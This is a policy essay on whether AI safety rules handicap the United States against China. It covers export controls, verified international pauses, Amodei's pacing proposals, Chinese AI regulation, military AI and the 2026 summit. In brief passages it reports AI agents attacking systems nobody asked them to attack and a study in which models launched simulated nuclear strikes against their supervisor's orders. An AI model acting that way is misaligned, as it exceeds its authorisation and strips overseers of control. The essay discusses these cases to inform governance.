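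The best reply is that sales may keep China dependent on American technology. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, domestic chip makers lose customers and the revenue they need to improve. Chinese engineers keep writing software for American hardware, and Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply. On this view, selling chips sacrifices some of today's lead to make the lead last longer, while a safety rule shrinks the lead without helping in the race. So a person can support chip sales and oppose safety rules without contradiction.

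Abiri partly supports this reply. He defends regulation but thinks export controls have done little to preserve the American lead and have pushed Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. Alexander denies that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones. Both think safety rules impose little burden, but they disagree about export controls, the policy Alexander considers most important to the race.

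Alexander answers that China has never let access to foreign technology stop it from developing its own, and would use American chips while it worked on replacements. Beijing's later behaviour supports him. Lawfare reports that after Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chip, even though it was better than the domestic ones they could get. Beijing wanted to push demand towards Chinese manufacturers, and a government that turns down a better chip for that reason is unlikely to let itself become dependent on foreign ones. But the episode also somewhat weakens the accusation, because chips that China declines to buy do not shrink America's lead.

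Other defences of chip sales are weaker. Some people say that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more resourceful, and others say that a very large American lead would frighten the Chinese government into a crash programme. Alexander points out that by the same reasoning the United States should welcome safety rules, which would make compute scarcer at home and keep the lead modest. Still, an inconsistency in Sacks's position would not show that he is wrong about safety rules, because he could be wrong about chip sales instead.

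### Rules that are meant to slow development

The argument that rules cost little is of little use to the AI leaders who called for a slowdown in September. Alexander defends disclosure, testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers because they barely slow anyone down. He expects the next demands, outside audits and location checks on chips, to cost perhaps another 1%. To work, a limit on the pace of development would have to slow developers more than these measures do.

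Alexander concedes that rules may one day be strong enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps just as China overcomes its chip shortage in the 2030s. He says the threat from China would then be a relevant objection. Abiri offers more to supporters of a slowdown by counting speed itself among the dangers. But quicker drug reviews and easier fundraising are evidence about rules that help companies move faster, so they cannot show that a country could safely slow down alone.

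According to Alexander, most people who want a pause are not asking for a unilateral one. Even Pause AI, which he describes as the most extreme campaign group, primarily wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

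## The case that rivalry calls for verified limits

People who want an international pause usually agree with Trump and Johnson that a country which stopped alone would fall behind, and many agree that falling behind China would be dangerous. They conclude that the United States should seek limits that also bind China, with inspectors to check whether China complies.

### Agreements between enemies

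The reasoning is older than modern AI. In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which became a standard work on nuclear negotiation. They assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would remain armed enemies but still had interests in common. Both wanted to avoid a war that started by accident or because one side feared that the other was about to strike, and to limit the destruction if war came anyway. Both were also paying for weapons that largely cancelled each other out. They counted any military cooperation that served these interests as arms control, including informal understandings and steps that one side took in the hope that the other would respond.

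In AI, if two rivals both cut their testing from six months to three, neither gains on the other, and both release models they understand less well.

On this account, states inspect each other because they distrust each other. The United States wanted to count Soviet missiles because it did not believe what Moscow told it, and it sends no inspectors to count British ones. Dodge and Hochberg object that a Chinese promise is worth little because the Communist Party stands above the law, but an agreement with good inspection does not depend on the promise.

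Inspectors have to catch a serious violation early enough to prevent breakout, but they don't have to catch every violation. Breakout means abandoning a limit, openly or secretly, fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Suppose a secret training programme needs six months to produce such an advantage, and inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing it each month. They would miss it for all six months about 26% of the time. A government that could restart its own programme within weeks might accept those odds, but one that had dismantled its laboratories probably would not.

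Schelling and Halperin are most convincing about dangers that threaten both sides, where Gray's paradox is also weakest. For example, Amodei said on CBS in September that the United States and China could probably agree not to let anyone use AI to make biological weapons. "Even the Chinese don't want that," he said, a phrasing that annoyed the journalist Alex Shultz (2026), who quotes it in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

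### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The company warned that this could come sooner than most institutions expect. According to Fortune (2026), it favoured a pause provided that several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on equal terms. Anthropic added that each must be able to "verify that the others have actually stopped" (quoted in Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

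A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that a pause by one laboratory would not be enough, because that company would lose ground to its competitors and the dangerous work would continue elsewhere. It concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. Equal conditions matter too, because a pause hurts a company about to start a large training run far more than one that has just finished.

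Anthropic compared what it had in mind to Cold War arms treaties but acknowledged that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a global pause was "practically impossible" because no superpower would willingly slow down with so much at stake. That is a fair forecast given how governments behave today, but it is less reliable if they come to think they could lose control of their own systems.

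The conditions are also convenient for Anthropic, which can endorse a pause that depends on Beijing's consent while it keeps training models. The Fudan commentary argues that Anthropic's talk of safety strengthens its position in the market. A reasonable test of sincerity is whether the people who set such conditions also work to make them achievable.

Employees of the leading laboratories asked for that work in July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 signed at first, and nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September. They asked Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the letter said the world does not yet have the technology or institutions for this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare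 for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their employers as increasingly agreeing that progress may soon require a slowdown that no laboratory can risk starting alone.

Someone who believes the handicap claim could sign that letter. Research on verification does not delay any American model, and it would help to settle whether an enforceable mutual limit is possible. Defenders of the claim usually assert an answer to that question without testing it. The Institute for Progress has since recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures, which it says would create an option to cooperate later. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, agrees that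 such tools are essential where trust is scarce, but warns in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the science is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

His colleague Anton Leicht adds that inspectors cannot check a limit until someone defines it, and the companies have not agreed on what a "paced" laboratory would limit. It could be the abilities of its models, its use of compute, or the share of its resources that goes into building new systems.

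### Treaties to halt development

Some researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. To prevent that, they have drafted agreements under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of computing operations used to train a model and ban research that makes dangerous abilities easier to reach. The ban is needed because better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute, so a cap alone would lose its effect over time. Members would also track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. People could keep using the AI that already exists.

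Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so the United States probably cannot slow down for that long without an agreement.

Johnson starts from the same fact but rejects a moratorium because the United States could lose its lead, while Lifland wants a deal with China because the lead is too short to be of much use. Their disagreement is partly about how long it takes to make AI safe. If six months of extra research were enough, a leader might manage it alone, but no plausible lead would cover ten years, and the leader would then have to reach an agreement or accept the risk.

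### Securing the lead first

Others accept that safety takes time but think a country should gain that time by getting further ahead. Aschenbrenner argued this in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote, because in a tight race each side would abandon caution for fear that the other would reach superintelligence first. A country with a comfortable lead would have time to stop and fix a fault.

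Anthropic makes a similar argument in a paper describing two possible versions of 2028. In the better one, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened controls on chips, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models and adopted AI faster themselves. In the worse one, China is close behind and the competition is unstable. Anthropic has therefore both set conditions for a joint pause with China and recommended a policy for getting far ahead of it.

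Verified limits slow both sides down, whereas a large lead gives one side room to slow down by itself, and it improves safety only if that side eventually does so. An eight-month lead over China does not give an American company eight months to spare if its nearest American competitor is three weeks behind. To use a national lead for safety, the government would have to make all its leading developers slow down together, or at least permit them to agree to do so. People who want the lead for the sake of safety therefore need a unilateral rule eventually. Trump, who cites the lead as a reason for not wanting rules or a deal, gives no sign of planning to use it that way.

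A growing lead may also alarm the rival. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, raises this possibility in *The Race to What?* (2026), citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. If Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Nobody can say how likely this is, but the danger grows with the size of the lead, so a larger lead would give more time for safety while making an attack more likely.

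### Amodei's two essays

Amodei tries to combine the two remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up AI research, and because a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

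Amodei proposes three steps, though he does not insist on their order. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

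China matters well before the last step because it limits how far the democracies may slow down. In passages that Shultz quotes, Amodei says the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If it went further, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. They might then lose control of their systems, or keep control and use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. To protect the lead, he asks Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling, unauthorised distillation and the remote use of data centres outside China.

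Amodei partly rejects the handicap claim. He thinks the United States can slow down alone, as long as the delay is no longer than its lead. But he also hopes that slowing down would provide "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. If the lead is eight months, the rest of that time would have to come from a longer lead or a slower China. He writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, which can be true only if China slows too, either because it has less to copy or because it has agreed to.

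The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and deals mainly with American legislation. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He still wants to coordinate with China, but without offering it chips ("while also holding the line on export controls"), and in a footnote he welcomes the new hotline for AI incidents. He has become more willing to talk to Beijing since the start of the year, when he wrote that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop.

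*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. That condition removes his first reason for opposing a pause. His other two reasons would apply to a global freeze as much as to an American one, so it is unclear how warmly he would welcome the agreement if China offered it.

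Amodei's most specific proposal is that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow.

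Gould and Bostock estimated the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total exceeds 60 days because the wait recurs with each new AI model, but it stays small because researchers keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland got similar results for earlier milestones: a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on a model of events that have not happened.

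The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14 days. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

If the estimates are roughly right and the United States starts with a lead of well over four months, it could adopt the 60-day wait alone and still be ahead of China at the end. But four months is much less than the year or two that Amodei wanted, let alone the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. A unilateral limit mild enough to preserve the lead gives safety researchers little extra time. This is the best argument for a limit that also applies to China, and it does not require trusting China.

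### The charge of containment

Beijing rejected the September essay within two days. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

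Chinese commentators gave fuller reasons in *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei admits that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to widen the American lead by restricting China's chips, computing power and access to models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, said governance should not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

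*Global Times* is a state newspaper and chose experts to fit the state's views, but Xiang is right that Amodei's essay seeks both cooperation and containment. From Beijing, his plan looks like an offer in which the United States slows down only as much as it can without losing its lead, while China goes without advanced chips and lets inspectors in.

One reply to Xin's objection is that a mutual limit does not have to preserve the ranking. The objection is correct if both countries stop today, because China would stay as far behind as it is now for as long as the freeze lasted. Dodge and Hochberg object to the opposite, a ceiling that lets China catch up. Negotiators could look for something in between, such as a ceiling that lets China close half the gap before both sides stop.

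As part of the bargain, Washington could also offer to relax export controls once inspection was working. This would turn them from a means of keeping China behind into an incentive for it to agree. Amodei cannot easily propose this, since he wants to keep the controls whatever China does.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib take China's objection more seriously in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's progress. This threat differs from containment only if the United States would withdraw it once China agreed. Chinese officials have little reason to assume that it would, because prominent Americans want to keep advanced chips from China with or without a deal.

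Singer thinks Beijing's refusal in September 2026 probably reflects the state of relations with Washington more than a settled view, and that Beijing could change its position as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is a guess, but it suggests that the refusal doesn't prove China will never agree.

### Between acting alone and waiting for a treaty

A treaty could take years to negotiate, and the United States might lose ground if it acted alone in the meantime. Conditional rules are meant to avoid both problems. One state takes a limited first step, and what it does next depends on how other states respond.

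The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a version for the Cold War in 1962. A government announces a small concession that it can make safely, carries it out where the other side can see it, and invites a concession in return. It goes further only if it gets one. President Kennedy did something similar in 1963, when he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project similarly suggests starting with domestic rules and then trying to extend them abroad. Lifland would begin with a much larger step. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

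Under a chips-for-inspection deal, Washington would license advanced chips for particular Chinese data centres in batches, and would send each new batch only if inspectors could see how the operators had used the last one. China would get computing power and the United States would get information it now lacks. But Washington could not take back chips it had already delivered, and the inspectors would learn nothing about data centres that run on Chinese chips. China would also have to find the offer worth accepting, and Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 even when the sale did not require inspections.

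A rule can also be written to lapse if the rival does not match it. Congress could attach such a condition to Amodei's waiting period. Suppose it imposed a 60-day wait for six months, renewable only if China adopted the same wait and allowed outsiders to check it. Suppose also that American companies finished two new generations of models in that time, and that researchers work one and a half times as fast with each generation as with the one before. During each wait, researchers using the older model would take 60 days to do what they could have done in 40 with the new one. The two waits would therefore delay them by 40 days in total, or somewhat more if the lost work would have sped up later research.

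If China matches the rule, both countries lose about the same amount of time, and the gap between them hardly changes. Each also gets 60 days to study every new model before using it to build the next. If China refuses, the rule ends, and an eight-month American lead will have shrunk to between six and seven months. China might prefer to keep talking while only American companies wait, but the expiry date limits what it can gain by stalling.

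Cheating is harder to deal with, because outsiders can see far less of whether a company is using a new model for research inside its laboratory than they can of a data centre. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check this in San Francisco. China would have to let people the US government trusted do the same in Beijing and Hangzhou, or the two governments would need to choose a limit that is easier to observe, such as one on chips. American companies that disliked the wait would also benefit from a finding that China had not complied, so Congress would have to decide carefully who made that judgement.

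A lapse clause makes sense for a waiting period or a cap on training, because keeping either one puts the United States at a greater disadvantage if China refuses to do the same. It does not suit incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which barely slow a leader down and help Americans find faults in American models whatever China does. If those rules lapsed when China refused to match them, China could limit how well the United States understands its own AI.

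## What China and the United States have bound themselves to

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. Its internet regulator began writing them in 2021, and Sheehan counts over half a dozen. So if the handicap claim's first premise means that China does not regulate AI, it is false. The premise could still be true if it means that China lacks the restraints that would matter most in a race, such as limits on how fast companies build stronger models or on how the military uses them.

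### Chinese rules from 2021 to 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China polices what people read and post online, and its AI rules grew out of that work. The earliest, issued at the end of 2021, covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which videos, articles and products a user sees. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion had to describe it in a government registry. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations, and delivery platforms had to protect couriers when using algorithms to assign their orders and set their pay and hours.

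China's rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023. Anyone offering tools that fabricate faces, voices or scenes had to label the results, check users' identities and make sure that people had agreed to have their faces or voices edited. The regulator finished the rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which soon made them look too narrow.

China responded with interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, which Sheehan considers by far the most consequential of the Chinese rules. Their main purpose is to stop chatbots from producing content that breaks China's controls on information. The first draft, in April 2023, would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. No developer could have guaranteed this, and Beijing was evidently willing to soften the rule. The final version only requires companies to take effective steps towards accuracy.

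Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. Other recent rules deal with psychological harm to users and with jobs lost to AI. For example, a December 2025 draft on AI companions would have required chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over if a user talked of suicide.

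### How a chatbot gets permission

A company must test its own generative model and register it with the government before offering it to the Chinese public. Under technical guidance published by China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting people to subvert state power to age discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It then draws at least 1,000 of the questions at random and puts them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

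Two further tests check when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions the company has marked as off limits, but no more than 5% of another set, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture. Without the second test, a company could pass by building a chatbot that avoided politics. The company must also sample its training data and discard any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

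The company sends the results to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which can run its own tests before passing the application to Beijing. Businesses that build on a model someone else has registered go through a simpler procedure.

At first this slowed releases. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for permission, and others moved from chatbots to industrial uses of AI after seeing the requirements. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. The process later sped up. The regulator had registered 302 generative services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Sheehan thinks enforcement became more reasonable because officials who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with the companies.

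### Catching up under regulation

When the generative AI measures took effect, China's best models were far behind the American ones and seemed likely to fall further behind. Instead, Chinese companies began to produce models that were about as capable as American ones and more efficient. In early 2025, DeepSeek's success reduced the value of American technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars. Sheehan concludes that regulation and competition are compatible, and points out that China's testing requirements are far more burdensome than either version of Trump's order on voluntary testing.

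Sheehan argues that access to capital, researchers and computing power matters much more than policy, and does not claim that the rules caused the recovery. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country. The same factors later helped American companies, which have more money and chips, regain some of their advantage. Beijing got the manner of regulating right, in Sheehan's view. It issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Chinese officials call this approach "small, fast, flexible".

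China might have caught up sooner without the rules, but nobody can test that. Its experience does show that a testing regime much heavier than anything in American law did not hold the country back enough to outweigh its other strengths. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the handicap claim.

The Chinese case is less of a problem for someone who worries about delays to the leader, because China's companies had two protections that American ones lack. First, while Baidu waited for permission, its Chinese users could not lawfully switch to ChatGPT, which Beijing blocks and OpenAI does not offer there, and its domestic competitors had to wait too. An American company that held back a model for five months would lose customers around the world to any foreign company that did not. Second, Chinese developers were building on what others had already done, so they could keep learning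 from published American work while they waited.

### What the rules leave alone

The interim measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The measures don't cap computing power or require developers to wait between one generation of models and the next, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model as large as its chips allow and use it to design the next one before asking for permission to release anything. China regulates release much more strictly than the United States does, but it leaves development about as free.

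Most state use of AI also falls outside the measures, because they cover services offered to the public. An army that uses a model to plan operations is not offering such a service, and neither is a security ministry that uses one to sift through surveillance. The measures protect the Communist Party from embarrassing chatbot output, so they were unlikely to restrict the party's own use of AI.

Even the 90% threshold is strict enough for only some dangers. A chatbot that gives unacceptable answers about history one time in ten is a nuisance to censors, but the same failure rate on biological weapons would let a terrorist get working instructions by asking repeatedly. The 2024 guidance does tell companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but none of the 31 risks in its question test covers these abilities.

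The critics are right that China's rules mostly control content and do not show that Beijing would slow its developers down for safety. Those who also call the rules irrelevant to safety are less convincing, because Beijing now has much of what it would need to restrain developers, including officials who know the models, a list of every public AI service and the power to keep a product off the market. It could add questions about biological weapons to the test by revising a technical standard, without a new law. Washington would have to create most of this before it could make such a test compulsory.

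### China's plans for catastrophic risk

Chinese policy documents cover extreme dangers more fully than the binding rules do. The standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The second version lists the risks that people lose control of AI and that AI spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Companies have no legal duty to follow it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, but it sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

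In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that include testing their models for dangerous behaviour and investing in frontier safety research. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks with "red lines" that a model should not cross. Both are voluntary, like the policies of American companies, and depend on each company's willingness to act against its own commercial interest.

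When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. Other Chinese officials were friendlier to the general idea of governing AI. On 28 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the new bilateral talks with Washington meant that China had changed its approach. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

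Foreign minister Wang Yi went a little further in October. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang says the two countries have the ability and the responsibility to govern AI together, keep it under human control and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". None of this implies that China wants AI to develop more slowly, and Wang also called AI a source of common prosperity. Neither official offered to limit what Chinese companies train.

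China also has a practical reason to prefer the UN. Most UN members are developing countries that want access to AI, so Beijing can expect more support there for sharing the technology than for rules that would leave American companies ahead. China has courted these countries since 2023 with a Global AI Governance Initiative, an action plan and the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, observe that the UN's forum on AI is making progress. But a limit on frontier training concerns very few countries, and two of them could negotiate it without the other 190.

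### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Both countries are less constrained in military AI than in civilian AI. The main American policy has been Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It concerns weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can differ from one weapon to another. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from several senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive them. Developers must show in realistic tests that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including those that defend bases and ships against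 incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

This is a unilateral rule, and a fragile one. A directive is departmental policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

Hegseth, by contrast, puts speed first. His AI strategy of January 2026 called for the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that the "risks of not moving fast enough" outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. His view applies the handicap claim to war. An official who takes it seriously will see a long test as a delay to cut, even if Directive 3000.09 still requires the test.

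### China's position and the voting record

China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Campaigners welcomed this until they looked at how China defined such weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and called a weapon unacceptable only if it had all five of these features: it is lethal, it operates with no human involvement at any stage, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn beyond what its makers expected.

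Few generals would want the kind of weapon the ban covers. It would still allow a drone that hunts for tanks by itself but obeys a recall signal, or one that can tell soldiers from civilians. China can therefore support the ban without giving up anything its army is likely to build. Its armed forces have published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell what reviews a Chinese weapon goes through.

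The two states' signatures and votes on military AI since 2023 are as follows.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action from a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| February 2023 | US-drafted political declaration on military AI and autonomy | Author | Did not endorse |
| November 2023 | First UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (committee vote) | For | Abstained |
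| September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action" from a follow-up summit in Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Joined | Joined |
| November 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (committee vote) | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Declaration from a third summit in A Coruña, Spain | Did not sign | Did not sign |

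None of these texts is legally binding or provides for inspections. China has usually stayed out of those led by the United States or its allies. The United States has changed its position more than China has. In 2023 and 2024 it was recruiting other countries to its principles, but by the end of 2025 it was voting against a resolution that most of the world supported. Hegseth cannot fairly say that China has not reciprocated American restraint, because the United States has been giving up even its non-binding commitments.

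### Would a limit weaken an army?

The best military argument for autonomy is that radio links fail. In Ukraine, each side jams the other's drones, and a drone that has lost contact with its pilot is useless unless it can finish the attack alone. Arbel and Tokson report that both Russia and Ukraine now use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Speed is another reason, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to several missiles arriving at once.

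Suppose an army launches 100 drones and the enemy jams communications with 60 of them on the way. If a human must approve every strike, only the other 40 can attack, and if 80% of those hit, the army destroys 32 targets. If all 100 can attack without approval but only 60% hit the right target, it destroys 60. Requiring approval for each strike would therefore cut the number of targets destroyed by nearly half, while requiring better testing would add ten if it raised the autonomous drones' accuracy from 60% to 70%.

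The calculation leaves out what happens when the drones choose the wrong target. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Such accidents also make commanders reluctant to switch a system on, and even a fast weapon adds little to an army's strength if its own side does not trust it.

Language models raise the same problem at a higher level of command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews experiments in which models played the leaders of rival countries. In a 2024 study, all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action, although peaceful moves were more common. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes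 against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the simulated wars had no real consequences. But a general would need evidence that the problem had gone away before relying on newer models. Fujimoto and Benz argue that current safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models will behave reliably in military use.

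Whether a limit weakens an army therefore depends on what it limits. Requiring testing and the ability to call off an attack mostly gives a force better weapons, and a sensible army would want both whatever its enemy did. A ban on attacking without approval would weaken a force wherever jamming is heavy, so a state has good reason to accept it only if its rivals do too. In his instruction, Hegseth treats all these limits as obstacles to speed, but only the ban clearly is one.

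### Human control of nuclear weapons

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is the clearest case of a limit that both states accept. The United States had already adopted the same rule on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The sequence shows that a state can adopt a rule alone, and later agree on it with a rival, without suffering in between, though it does not prove that the American example persuaded Beijing.

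Both leaders gave up little by making the promise, because neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine. The temptation to do so is strongest for a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that situation. A country with missiles on submarines, which would survive a first strike, needs such a system less.

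The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network in which AI sorts incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to connect nuclear command and communications to the network. If software mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch, the United States would still have complied with the statement, because a human made the decision. The two governments also have no way to check each other's systems.

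### What the September summit produced

Official talks on AI between the two countries stopped after a single meeting in May 2024. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Reuters reported in early September that Bessent would lead the American side in talks planned for mid-September, which Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, calls the first devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term. The two sides ended up discussing AI during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry describing this as the first dialogue.

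Expectations for Xi's state visit to Washington later that month were low. On 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi seemed to disagree. The same day, he urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

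After the visit, the White House published the American text of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it with the Chinese text, and the two match closely. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two results. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. Washington also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while Beijing used "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis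 communications, and it does not call any of the results a breakthrough.

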